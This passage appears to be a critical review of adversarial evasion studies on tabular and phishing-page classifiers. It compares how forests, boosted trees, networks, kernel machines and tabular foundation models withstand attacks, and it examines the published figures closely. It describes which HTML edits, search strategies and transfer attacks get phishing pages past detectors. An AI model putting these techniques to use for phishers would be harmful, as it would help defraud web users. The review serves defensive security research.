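| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 97.1 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 62.5 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 96.7 | 3.9 | 20.2 | 17.5 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 97.4 | 3.6 | 16.3 | 46.6 |
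| RLN (network) | 94.4 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 17.1 |
| TabNet (network) | 93.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 37.5 |
| TabTransformer (network) | 93.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |

The random forest came second to a network that also produced the most false positives. If the two had the same false positive rate, the network's lead of about nine points might shrink or disappear.

Depth cannot explain this ranking, because the five specialised networks range from 8.3% to 56.9% and the two tree ensembles are 32 points apart. STG has gates that learn to switch features off, and one guess is that the features it kept were hard to change within the rules.

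The forest's rank also depends on the table. On a table of credit applications, it again came second to STG, with 27.5% to STG's 52.6%. On a table of intensive-care patients, it fell from 49.3% to 11.0%, and only TabNet did worse.

### The strength of the attacks

The forest's 48.3% on the phishing table probably overstates its robustness. On the credit table, the direct attack left the forest at 27.5%, but rows computed to fool VIME left it at 6.5%. The direct attack could have found those rows too, so its search must have missed many changes that would have worked. On the phishing table, the foundation models' detection rates more than halved when the search ran for 200 rounds instead of 50, and the main tests used 100. Stopping the search too early overstates the trees' robustness most, because the search is the only direct attack used on them.

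Gradient attacks can also make a network look more robust than it is. TabICL caught 82.9% of phishing addresses when Djilani and colleagues used only the first, gradient-based stage of the attack, and 20.2% when they used both stages.

Simonetto and colleagues compared attacks that obey the rules with attacks that don't. Among networks with ordinary training, resistance to one kind was unrelated to resistance to the other. Testing with attacks that ignore the rules can therefore rank models in the wrong order, as well as exaggerate the damage.

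On the phishing table, the forest withstood transfer attacks much better than the boosted trees did. Rows computed on TabPFNv2 left the forest at 82.2% and the boosted trees at 53.1%, while rows computed on TabICL left the forest at 86.5% and the boosted trees at 61.3%. On the intensive-care table, the forest fell from 49.3% to 29.0% with TabPFNv2 and 27.7% with TabICL, and the boosted trees fell from 80.4% to 57.3% and 56.7%. Foundation models like these are convenient substitute models for an attacker, who needs some labelled rows but doesn't have to train anything.

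A strong enough attack can erase the differences between models. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi et al., 2025) describes an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. It changes influential features of a row until the label flips, then narrows the gap between the last version that failed and the first that succeeded. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values as long as the row still evades the model.

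This attack succeeded against logistic regression 97.4% of the time on a table of credit-card applications, compared with 95.9% for a random forest, 95.8% and 96.1% for two kinds of boosted trees, and 96.8% for TabPFN. On three small tables, it succeeded 100% of the time against every model. An earlier attack by Agarwal and Ratha on the same credit data succeeded only 32.4% of the time against a decision tree, compared with 59.5% for logistic regression and 60.7% for a deep network. Kazoom and colleagues succeeded against their own decision tree 95.7% of the time, so the tree's apparent advantage in the earlier results may have come from the weaker attack.

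These success rates count every changed prediction equally, regardless of how much the attack altered the row, and an attacker who can change a row without limit can evade any model. The number of rounds the attack needed gives no consistent ranking either. Of these models, TabPFN took the fewest rounds to evade on one small table and the most on another. None of the five tables contains data about web pages.

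### Kernel machines

Kernel machines allow a comparison between networks and a nonlinear model without stacked layers. A kernel machine scores a row x by its similarity to the training rows x₁ to xₙ:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ).

The similarity K shrinks as the distance between two rows grows, and training sets the weights α.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that kernel machines generally lost accuracy more slowly than neural networks on images, with a gap of up to 70 percentage points on some two-class tasks. They then compared a fully connected network with two kernel machines on three tables: Mohammad and McCluskey's phishing collection, Bank Marketing (whether customers accept an offer) and Adult (people's incomes). The first kernel machine, kernel ridge regression, measures distance in a fixed way, while the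 second, a recursive feature machine, also learns which features should count most.

Their attack on the tables, CaFA, is designed to produce feasible rows. It first collects rules about the type and range of each feature, and infers others from combinations of values that never occur together in the data. A gradient attack then alters the row, treating each feature according to its type. Finally, a logic solver checks the altered row against the rules and, if necessary, adjusts some features to make it comply.

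The following are accuracies in percent after the final step.

| Table | Attack budget | Network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | none | 94.8 | 92.6 | 95.2 |
| | 0.01 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 63.5 |
| | 0.03 | 38.1 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| | 0.075 | 31.5 | 32.2 | 41.8 |
| Bank Marketing | none | 87.8 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| | 0.01 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| | 0.03 | 80.8 | 85.6 | 66.2 |
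| | 0.075 | 64.6 | 85.9 | 70.8 |
| Adult | none | 84.3 | 72.4 | 80.8 |
| | 0.01 | 64.2 | 51.2 | 38.0 |
| | 0.03 | 61.3 | 45.4 | 33.7 |
| | 0.075 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 30.4 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the network on phishing and Bank Marketing, and that the network is more robust on Adult. But on phishing, only the recursive feature machine is clearly ahead, while kernel ridge regression is level with the network or behind it. On Bank Marketing, only kernel ridge regression is clearly ahead, and the recursive feature machine does worse than the network at the two smaller budgets.

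The percentages cover only rows that comply with the rules, so the rows may differ between models and budgets. This probably explains some odd results. Kernel ridge regression did better on phishing at a budget of 0.03 than at 0.01, although a larger budget should only help the attacker. On Bank Marketing, before the adjustment step, its accuracy at the largest budget was 91.9%, higher than with no attack. Gaps of a few points in this table mean little, but the recursive feature machine's lead of 10 to 22 points on phishing is harder to dismiss.

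The budgets are also hard to translate into page edits. The phishing features are whole numbers, so none of them can change by 0.01. Presumably the attack changed some features by whole numbers even at the smallest budget, but the budget doesn't show how many features it changed.

The study leaves tree ensembles to future work, so it doesn't show how a forest would compare. Both kernel machines were much less robust than the network on the Adult dataset, which weakens the idea that removing the layers makes a model robust.

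### Training on attacked rows

Simonetto and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked rows with their correct labels, helped all five of their networks on the phishing table. Djilani and colleagues attacked the same networks again and got results within four points of theirs. For the foundation models, they kept the weights fixed and substituted attacked versions for labelled rows that the model reads. These are their detection rates under the full attack, in percent.

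| Model | Ordinary version | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 9.1 | 91.8 |
| STG | 56.9 | 89.8 |
| TabICL | 20.2 | 75.6 |
| TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 69.4 |
| VIME | 47.1 | 67.8 |
| TabTransformer | 8.3 | 52.9 |
| RLN | 10.6 | 52.3 |

TabNet rose from eighth of the nine models to first, and all seven networks overtook the ordinary forest's 48.3%. The comparison is one-sided, though, because the researchers did not give the forest or the boosted trees the same kind of training, which can also make tree models harder to evade.

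After adversarial training, TabNet caught 99.5% of unaltered phishing addresses, but its false positives need checking because it may simply flag nearly everything. After the same training on the credit table, TabNet detected nothing in the class of interest, even without an attack, and STG's detection rate fell from 66.0% to 16.7%. The foundation models got only slightly worse. Their precision on the phishing table implies that false positives rose from about 4% to about 6%.

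Besides adversarial training, adding synthetic rows to the training data can make a network more resistant to evasion. When Simonetto and colleagues tried this on the phishing table, some networks with ordinary training and synthetic rows resisted better than networks with adversarial training alone. For the small network that Rajhans and Khawarev tested, adversarial training with single-step attacks raised average accuracy under attack by 8 to 12 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered data by 2 to 4.

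The attack used in training has to be strong. When Djilani and colleagues used only the gradient stage of their attack to prepare TabPFNv2's labelled rows, the model caught 94.7% of phishing addresses under that stage. Under the full attack, it caught 25.9%, compared with 25.2% when it had no defence.

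## The same phishing detectors against attackers who search

In the first SpacePhish experiments, the attacker guessed two features and never learned whether the guess had worked. Later experiments used the same 57 features and two collections of pages but much better attacks, with many more kinds of edit. In some of these experiments, the attacker could also see the detector's score.

### A more damaging blind edit

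In their extended version, Yuan and colleagues kept the attacker blind but tested a long list of new edits to a page's HTML. Some are invisible to visitors, some change the page slightly, and others are obvious, such as a new background colour. The most damaging one was invisible and added a large amount of hidden content. These are the average detection rates on the 100 phishing pages from each collection:

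| Model | Features | DeltaPhish: before | DeltaPhish: after | Zenodo: before | Zenodo: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | HTML | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression | all | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | HTML | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Random forest | all | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Convolutional network | HTML | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
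| Convolutional network | all | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

With all features on DeltaPhish, the forest fell from 0.945 to 0.037, further than either of the other models. With HTML features alone, it fell from 0.947 to 0. The 50 retrained forests varied little this time, with a standard deviation of 0.017 for the all-features version, so retraining would not have helped a defender.

The forest did best in only one of the four comparisons, the one that used all features on Zenodo. There it could rely on the address features, which the edit did not target. A forest trained on Zenodo's HTML features alone caught 3% of the pages.

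Yuan and colleagues singled out this edit after seeing the results of every edit, which a blind phisher could not do. Their tables cover 22 HTML edits, most of which had little effect. On DeltaPhish, only this edit and one other brought the all-features forest below 0.85. The other edit added suspicious-looking links and left the forest at 0.48, logistic regression at 0.62 and the network at 0.79. Across the 22 edits on DeltaPhish, the all-features network scored higher than the forest in 10, lower in 3 and the same in 9. On Zenodo the forest never scored lower than the network, but it usually led by a single point.

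One edit encoded the page's markup so that the extractor could no longer read it. With HTML features alone, all three models then caught every page on DeltaPhish and none on Zenodo. Deleting the HTML had the same effect, so the extractor probably found no content in the encoded pages. Whether a model classifies an empty page as phishing depends on its training pages, and the type of classifier made no difference here.

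Small changes to the address, such as swapping two letters of the domain, produced yet another ranking of the detectors. Some HTML features compare the page with its address, so these changes affected even the HTML-only detectors. On Zenodo, the network fell from 0.86 to about 0.50 and the forest from 0.90 to about 0.74, while logistic regression stayed near 0.80.

### The contest detectors and combined attacks

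Yuan and colleagues also tried the new edits on the eight detectors from the public evasion contest. The table gives each detector's average score over the contest's 10 phishing pages.

| Detector | No edit | Hidden content | Encoded markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
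| 7 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Each edit lowered the scores of four detectors and had no real effect on the other four. Detectors 7 and 8 withstood both edits. This clear split suggests that the detectors differ in how they process the HTML, whatever classifiers they use.

Another set of experiments combined page edits with edits inside the detector. The paper's abstract highlights a fall in detection from 0.95 to 0 when an attacker does both, but hidden content alone had already caused the same drop for the HTML-only forest on DeltaPhish. Pairing hidden content with an internal edit that adds text left the all-features models with the same scores as hidden content alone: 0.22 for the network, 0.04 for the forest and 0.17 for logistic regression. On Zenodo, one combination was weaker than its page edit alone, leaving the HTML-only forest at 0.15 instead of 0.03.

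One combination, hidden content plus the removal of the page's forms, lowered all eight scores on the contest detectors. The researchers could only submit pages to these detectors, so they presumably deleted the forms from the actual pages. A phishing page without a form has no obvious way to collect a password.

### Choosing edits by the score

Montaruli and colleagues let the attacker see the detector's score after each change. They worked out how to counter each of the 22 HTML features, designed 14 kinds of edit, and added two more from SpacePhish. The edits hide or disguise suspicious-looking elements, or add harmless-looking ones that visitors can't see. All of them leave the page looking and working as before.

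Eleven of the edits have their full effect the first time. The other five add elements, so each repetition shifts a ratio a little further. The search tries each of the 11 one-off edits once, then runs five rounds of the repeatable ones, keeping only changes that lower the score. That makes 11 + 5 × 5 = 36 queries, although the researchers report that about 30 were enough.

They also set every detector's cutoff so that it wrongly flagged 1% of benign pages, which removes one objection to the earlier comparisons. These are the detection rates on DeltaPhish:

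| Model | Features | No attack | Cheap blind edit | Informed blind edit | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | HTML | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | all | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | HTML | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | all | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Convolutional network | HTML | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Convolutional network | all | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

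Unequal false positive rates therefore don't explain the HTML-only forest's lead over the network against the low-effort edit, 0.90 to 0.33. But that lead shrank to one point when the attacker knew the extractor's cutoff, and it disappeared when the attacker could search.

Detection rates may have fallen at slightly different speeds across the models. After the 11 one-off edits, the all-features forest still caught 53% of the pages, while every other model caught less than half. This is only weak evidence of extra resistance, because with 100 test pages the margin of error on that 53% is about 10 points either way. The repeatable edits then cut every model's detection rate to nearly zero within a few more queries. These edits change the balance between the page's own elements and external ones, which all three types of model relied on.

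The models with all 57 features failed too, even though the attacker never changed the address. Montaruli and colleagues conclude that address features add little robustness. DeltaPhish is a poor test of that conclusion because its address features were weak even before the attack.

### Fewer edits or fewer queries

Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Phishing Webpage Detectors via Heuristic Search Techniques*, used the same 16 kinds of edit and asked how few of them an attacker needs. Besides the three models already discussed, they attacked a fully connected network and an ensemble that averages a decision tree, a random forest and boosted trees. They kept the 100 phishing pages used in the attacks out of the training data. They report drawing 4,000 pages from each collection, split evenly between phishing and legitimate pages. That is impossible for DeltaPhish, which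 has only 1,012 phishing pages, so the make-up of its training set is unclear.

They compared three search methods. Beam search keeps the three most promising versions of the page at each step and extends all of them. Monte Carlo tree search tries many random continuations before choosing an edit. Simulated annealing picks edits at random and sometimes keeps one even though it raises the score. Each search stops once the score is below 0.1, well under the usual cutoff of 0.5, so it probably makes more edits than an attacker would need to get below the cutoff.

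The average phishing score fell from 0.80 to 0.05 on Zenodo and from 0.82 to 0.03 on DeltaPhish. These appear to be average scores, although the abstract calls them detection rates. The next table gives averages over the five models with all features. It includes two blind attacks and Montaruli and colleagues' search for comparison.

| Attack | DeltaPhish: score | Edits | Queries | Zenodo: score | Edits | Queries |
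|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 blind edits from SpacePhish | 0.66 | 50 | 0 | 0.72 | 50 | 0 |
| 11 different edits at once, blind | 0.36 | 11 | 0 | 0.42 | 11 | 0 |
| Montaruli and colleagues' search | 0.02 | 21.8 | 36 | 0.02 | 21.8 | 36 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.03 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 0.05 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.03 | 5.7 | 465 | 0.06 | 5.9 | 872 |
| Beam search | 0.02 | 3.8 | 90 | 0.04 | 4.2 | 103 |

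Beam search needed about four edits where Montaruli and colleagues' method made 22, but it used nearly three times as many queries.

Simulated annealing needed the fewest queries of any search, and its settings suggest that it hardly used the score to choose edits. It keeps an edit that raises the score by d with probability

e^(-d/T),

where T, called the temperature, starts at 75 and shrinks by 5% per step for at most 30 steps. T therefore never falls below about 16. Since d cannot exceed 1, the search keeps even the worst possible edit at least 94% of the time. In effect, it applied random edits from the list until the score was low enough to stop, and about 11 edits sufficed. The number of edits almost equals the number of queries, as one would expect if the search rejected almost nothing. Most of the attack's strength seems to come from the list of edits, which Montaruli and colleagues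 had built by studying the features.

### What is left of the ranking

On DeltaPhish, Montaruli and colleagues' search reduced every model's detection to zero, so the models can't be ranked by final detection. Lo Re and colleagues' results also leave little possible difference between models to rank. Their averages cover five models and no score can be negative, so an average of 0.06 means no single model can have averaged much above 0.3.

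Within that narrow range, the ranking of the detectors depended on the search method. With all features, the forest resisted the three new methods better than logistic regression and the convolutional network did. Against Montaruli and colleagues' search, the forest failed completely and the convolutional network resisted more. Lo Re and colleagues suggest that a forest tolerates small changes but not large ones, which is plausible because 22 edits probably affect most of the trees. But the convolutional network had failed completely against the same search in Montaruli and colleagues' own tests, so its apparent resistance may depend on how each team trained it.

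Lo Re and colleagues also limited the attacker in a 50-page test of the all-features forest. Three edits chosen by beam search, or five chosen by Monte Carlo tree search, were enough to lower the forest's scores sharply. But with a limit of 36 queries, beam search lowered the average score only to about 0.4, just under the cutoff, and Monte Carlo tree search almost never got a page past the detector. The forest therefore looks fragile when judged by edits but fairly robust when judged by queries. A fair comparison of models needs the exact minimum effort required for evasion, which neither count gives.

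A phishing page from DeltaPhish shows how so few edits can defeat a forest. Lo Re and colleagues analysed it using Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its features. The forest gave the page a 0.117 probability of being benign, which rose to 0.817 after beam search made two edits to the page's links. The contribution of one feature, the share of useless links, went from -0.55 to +0.12, accounting for 0.67 of the 0.70 rise. Many of the forest's trees must have relied on this feature for this page, much as two of the three trees in the overlapping forest relied on B.

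Lo Re and colleagues' results on Zenodo conflict with Yuan and colleagues' earlier ones. None of Yuan and colleagues' 22 HTML edits took the all-features forest below 0.96 on Zenodo, and even overwriting 20 of the 22 HTML features inside the detector left it at 0.92. Lo Re and colleagues also edited only the HTML, but they brought the average score of the all-features models down to between 0.04 and 0.06, so their detectors must have depended much more on the HTML. This is possibly because the extractor queries outside services about each domain, and those services may have little data on pages collected years earlier. If so, address features may protect a detector better in use than they did in this test.

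### Transfer between the models

Lo Re and colleagues also tried transfer attacks with every pairing of their models. For models with all features, the table gives the percentage of edited DeltaPhish pages that each target misclassified. The columns show which model the search used.

| Target | Logistic regression | Random forest | Convolutional network | Fully connected network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
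| Logistic regression | 100 | 98.8 | 77.2 | 94.6 | 86.2 |
| Random forest | 92.2 | 99.6 | 85.5 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Convolutional network | 84.0 | 99.0 | 100 | 89.6 | 87.1 |
| Fully connected network | 14.7 | 5.3 | 34.3 | 74.8 | 34.0 |
| Ensemble | 88.2 | 99.6 | 76.2 | 88.0 | 82.4 |

The forest had no special resistance to attacks transferred from other models, unlike the forest that Djilani and colleagues attacked on a different phishing dataset. It did worse than logistic regression on Zenodo, where pages made against the other four models fooled the forest 72% to 100% of the time and logistic regression 57% to 87%. Pages made against the forest were also among the most likely to fool the other models, so an attacker who does not know the target's type could do well by practising on a forest.

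The fully connected network was the exception. Lo Re and colleagues think it learned more complex relationships among the features. Even pages made against the network itself fooled it only 74.8% of the time, which they attribute to retraining from different random starting weights. That explanation should apply to the convolutional network too, but pages made against that network fooled it every time. The same 74.8% appears for both feature sets on both collections, an unlikely coincidence if these are four separate measurements. The result also means little without the network's false positive rate.

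### Flagging unusual rows

A defender might try to catch edited pages by their odd features. Lo Re and colleagues placed anomaly detectors, which learn what ordinary rows look like and flag the rest, beside the phishing detectors. The table shows how often four of these anomaly detectors flagged pages from two of the searches and how often they flagged ordinary pages. Each cell gives the percentage for Zenodo, then for DeltaPhish.

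| Anomaly detector | Ordinary pages | Montaruli and colleagues' search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 12 / 13 | 33 / 34 | 23 / 26 |
| Local outlier factor | 7 / 9 | 36 / 27 | 28 / 23 |
| One-class support vector machine | 17 / 13 | 61 / 41 | 52 / 36 |
| Elliptic envelope | 26 / 27 | 88 / 80 | 68 / 75 |

The elliptic envelope caught the most attacks, but it also flagged more than a quarter of ordinary pages. The isolation forest flagged pages from beam search only about twice as often as ordinary ones. Attacks with fewer edits were harder to spot, so an attacker may have good reason to use extra queries to make fewer edits.

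Another defence looked for unusual patterns in the Shapley values. Its accuracy was 81% against Montaruli and colleagues' search and 67.5% against beam search. A classifier trained on artificially generated examples was only about 10% accurate against beam search.

### How much access phishers have

Yuan and colleagues doubt that attacks with many queries matter much in practice. Phishing is a cheap business in which most attempts fail. A page that evades the classifier soon ends up on a blocklist, and it still has to fool its visitors. A phisher who spreads a link on social media does not know which detector each victim uses, and so which one to query. Yuan and colleagues add that Liang and colleagues needed more than 24 hours of queries to crack Chrome's filter, and that the defender can undo such work by retraining. They argue that attackers with bigger budgets would design new pages instead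 of adjusting old ones.

Montaruli and colleagues reply that many detectors are available as online services, such as VirusTotal, which runs submitted files and addresses through many commercial scanners and accepts automated queries. VirusTotal mainly reports how each scanner classified a submission, so it is better evidence that attackers can get verdicts than that they can get scores. Lo Re and colleagues concede that real detectors may not reveal their scores. But filters built into browsers, such as Chrome's, run on the attacker's own computer, where nobody can limit the queries.

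Attackers may also need less effort than the number of queries per page suggests. Phishers reuse the same page on many sites, so they can use the result of one successful search across a whole campaign. If a campaign lasts less than a day, defenders have little time to retrain the detector in response.

The experiments give reason to doubt that withholding scores would protect these detectors. The hidden-content edit used no queries. Simulated annealing required little information beyond when to stop, which an attacker could learn from a plain verdict. The blind attack that made 11 edits at once brought average scores below 0.5 on both collections, although the averages don't show how many pages passed. Transferred pages usually fooled the forest without any queries to it.

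All these attackers had a good idea of the detectors' features, which real phishers may lack. Montaruli and colleagues designed their edits around the 22 HTML features in use, and the substitute models in the transfer tests used the same feature extractor as their targets. Where the features were unknown, the attacks were much less reliable, and hidden content had no effect on four of the eight contest detectors. Keeping the features secret, or changing them from time to time, may therefore protect a detector more than hiding its scores.

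Even if Yuan and colleagues are right about access, the forest does not regain its advantage. A phisher who cannot query the detector can only make blind edits, but a single blind edit cut the all-features forest's detection rate on DeltaPhish from 95% to 4%.

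## The cheapest successful edit, computed for four models

The attacks on the SpacePhish detectors were measured in edits or queries, but neither measure gives the least effort that would have worked. Allagan and colleagues calculated that minimum for each page against logistic regression, a random forest and two versions of boosted trees. The median was the same for all four models. Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on "feature economics rather than model complexity", but their figures support a weaker claim.

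### Prices and one-way edits

The pages come from Mohammad and McCluskey's collection, which has 4,898 phishing sites and 6,157 legitimate ones. Allagan and colleagues trained each model once on three quarters of the sites and kept the rest for testing. From the test set they took 300 phishing pages that all four models had classified correctly.

Their attacker can make only one-way edits, which move a feature towards its benign value. A feature at +1 can drop to 0 or -1, and one at 0 can drop to -1. Each edit has a price:

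| Feature group | Examples | +1 to 0 | +1 to -1 | 0 to -1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | links, forms, security certificate | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Semi-domain | length of domain registration, listing in Google | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | domain age, traffic, page rank, DNS record | 4 | 8 | 4 |

An edit counts as one unit of effort if a phisher can make it within a day, and as four if it takes several weeks. The attacker's edits can total at most 18 units. A stricter version of the list bars the attacker from changing any infrastructure feature to -1.

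Allagan and colleagues consider this attacker weak because allowing more kinds of edit could only make evasion easier. In other ways the attacker is unrealistically strong, since it edits features without the side effects of editing a page and has unlimited access to the model's classifications. Evasion might be harder for a phisher working on a real page.

### Uniform-cost search

To find the minimal evasion cost, they used uniform-cost search, which tries altered rows in order of increasing cost. The separate forest from the section on tree ensembles illustrates this search. Tree 1 votes for phishing if B is +1, tree 2 if C is +1, and tree 3 if A and E are both +1. On the invented page, A, B, C and E are all +1. In this example, A, B and C are surface features, and E, the domain's age, is an infrastructure feature.

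1. The program tries the unaltered row, at price 0. All three trees vote for phishing. The program then lists every row that one edit can produce: A, B or C at 0 for 1 unit or at -1 for 2 units, and E at 0 for 4 or at -1 for 8. D is already benign.
2. It tries the three rows that cost 1. Each still gets two votes, so the forest flags them all. From each of these rows, the program lists what one further edit can produce, such as A and B both at 0 for a total of 2.
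3. It tries the rows that cost 2. Lowering A, B or C alone to -1 achieves no more than lowering it to 0. But when A and B are both at 0, only tree 2 votes for phishing and the page passes.

The minimal evasion cost is therefore 2, since the program has already tried every row with a lower cost and none succeeded. In the overlapping forest, the search would stop at a cost of 1, because lowering B to 0 removes two votes.

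The search needs only the model's classifications, so it works on any classifier, whereas Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program needs the trees themselves. But the search may have to try many rows. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) reduces that number with A\*, which ranks each row by the size of the edit so far plus an estimate of the further edit needed to succeed. If the estimate is never too high, the first successful row is still the one that needs the smallest edit. For a linear model, the formula for the distance to the boundary can provide the estimate. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) describes faster searches, such as beam search, that don't guarantee the smallest edit.

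Allagan and colleagues didn't need such shortcuts. Even with all 30 features, evasion was so cheap that the median search took 0.3 seconds.

### The same median for all four models

The next table gives the results with all 30 features and the ordinary prices. The false positive rates follow from the published accuracies and detection rates.

| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees | XGBoost |
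|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, unaltered pages | 90.0% | 91.3% | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| False positive rate (calculated) | 5.2% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Median minimal evasion cost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Range of the middle half of pages | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Survival score | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Share of edits on the top three features | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

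A phisher could get the typical page past any of these models with one full surface change or two half changes. At a budget of 4 units, only 2% or 3% of pages still resisted. The phisher didn't need an exhaustive search, either. With a greedy search limited to 50 queries, the share of pages that resisted at a budget of 2 units was at most 8 percentage points higher than with the exact search.

The median cost of disguising a page is 2 under logistic regression, the forest and XGBoost. It misses differences between these models because costs are whole numbers and most fall between 1 and 3. At least a quarter of the pages have a cost of only 1 under logistic regression, while at least a quarter have a cost of 3 or more under the forest and XGBoost.

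The survival score takes in the whole distribution. If S(B) is the share of pages that cost more than B to disguise, then

score = (S(0) + S(1) + … + S(17)) / 18.

A page that needs an edit of at least 3 units to evade detection counts towards S(0), S(1) and S(2), so multiplying the score by 18 gives the average smallest successful edit, with pages that no edit can disguise counted as 18. This average is 1.66 units for the forest and XGBoost and 1.37 for the other two models, a difference of about 0.3 units.

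Neither the average of 1.37 nor the score behind it can be right. Every edit has a cost of at least 1, and a median of 2 means that about half the pages have a cost of at least 2, so the average must be at least about 1.5. For models that use only surface features, the published scores imply an average below 0.9, which is less than the minimum for a single edit. Allagan and colleagues cannot have calculated the scores exactly as they define them. If the same error affected every model, the gap between the models may still be about right, and the spread of costs suggests a difference in the same direction.

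That gap is probably more than sampling noise. If the models' published confidence intervals are treated as independent, the forest leads logistic regression by between 0.004 and 0.028. This interval covers only variation from the choice of pages. The researchers trained each model once, so it leaves out variation from retraining, which was sometimes large in the SpacePhish experiments.

All the models used a cutoff of 0.5, which favoured logistic regression because its false positive rate was more than twice the forest's. Raising the cutoff for logistic regression until the rates matched would have made it easier to evade, so the forest's small lead would probably have grown.

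### Three features take most of the edits

For each model, Allagan and colleagues counted the edits in the cheapest successful attacks and calculated the share made to the three most edited features. For the gradient-boosted trees, those features were the proportion of links that lead to other sites or nowhere, the state of the security certificate, and where the page's form sends its data. Logistic regression had the most concentrated edits, as expected of a linear model with uneven weights.

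They also recorded which feature each attack changed first. It was the same one in 85% of attacks on logistic regression, compared with 58% for the forest, 44% for XGBoost and 37% for the gradient-boosted trees. These figures need some caution because two edits add up to the same total in either order, so the program's tie-breaking rule partly decides which comes first. Random tie-breaking hardly changed the share of edits on the top three features, but the researchers report no such check for the first edit.

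Allagan and colleagues attribute the concentration to both the features' low edit costs and their influence on the model. One of their tests suggests that influence matters more. For the gradient-boosted trees, they multiplied the cost of surface edits by four and left the other costs unchanged, so that a surface edit cost as much as an infrastructure edit and more than a semi-domain edit. The same three features still accounted for 82% of the edits, presumably because the model relied on them heavily, and the median cost rose from 2 to 8. How much a model relies on each feature depends on its training, so this result does little to support the claim that the model doesn't matter.

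### The cost floor

The theoretical part of the argument is a proposition about what the researchers call a cost floor. Let c be the lowest cost of any single edit, here 1, and let α be the share of detected pages that one edit of cost c can get past a given model. Then at least a share α of the detected pages have a minimal evasion cost of c or less, and if α is at least one half, the median minimal evasion cost is at most c.

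If an edit costing c gets a page past the model, the cheapest successful edit for that page costs at most c. This holds for a share α of the pages, so if α is at least half, the median cost of the cheapest successful edit is at most c.

Allagan and colleagues then apply this to several models at once. If, under every model, a share α of pages can evade detection in one cheapest step, the limit holds for all of them, and they infer that changing the architecture cannot raise it. The mathematics is correct, but α depends on the model. The invented page counts towards α in the overlapping forest but not in the separate one. A designer can therefore escape the limit by finding a model with a smaller α, without changing the features or the prices.

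With all 30 features, the measured α was 0.31. Because this is below one half, the proposition does not limit the median, and the shared median of 2 is only an experimental result. For a set of seven surface features, α was 0.62, which forces the median down to 1. Even then, the proposition adds little, because the researchers measured α as the share of pages with a minimal evasion cost of at most 1, which is the quantity the proposition is supposed to limit.

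A limit that applied to all useful models would have to account for false positives, because a model that flags every page cannot be evaded, and the proposition does not rule out such a model. Suppose that 2 units of edits turn a phishing page's row into the row of a real legitimate page. Any model that correctly passes the legitimate page must then pass the edited one too. An experimenter could find the fewest units needed to do this for every phishing page in the collection. No model that passes those legitimate pages could require more edits than that to evade. Allagan and colleagues did not do this calculation, which would be a much better test of their claim.

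### Taking away the cheap edits

They did test detectors with fewer features. One feature set kept eight, mostly about infrastructure but including the certificate. Another kept seven surface features.

| Features and prices | Accuracy | Median cost | Cannot be evaded: logistic regression | Cannot be evaded: tree ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, ordinary | 93–97% | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Seven surface features, ordinary | 86–87% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
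| Eight features, ordinary | 87–90% | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Eight features, strict | 87–90% | 2 | 0% | 17–19% |

"Cannot be evaded" means that no sequence of allowed edits within the budget of 18 worked. The median covers only the pages that could be evaded.

Dropping 22 features lowered each model's accuracy by five or six points and, at ordinary prices, gave almost no protection. The certificate was still cheap to change, and at least 97% of the cheapest attacks began with it. Under the strict prices, attackers could no longer disguise 17% to 19% of pages from the three tree ensembles, but they could still get every page past logistic regression. This is the largest difference between models in the study, and it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the choice of model makes no difference.

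It is also the result that most needs repeating. Allagan and colleagues explain that pages resisted when their certificate already had the benign value, so the attacker had no cheap edit. But the four models were supposed to face the same 300 pages, and under logistic regression 99.7% of the cheapest attacks began with one feature, apparently the certificate. At most one page could then have started with a benign certificate. It is also odd that the share of pages that could be evaded for 1 unit fell from 28% to 15% under the strict prices. The barred edits cost at least 4, so barring them could not have affected any evasion that cost 1. Either the pages differed between the tests or the published figures come from different models.

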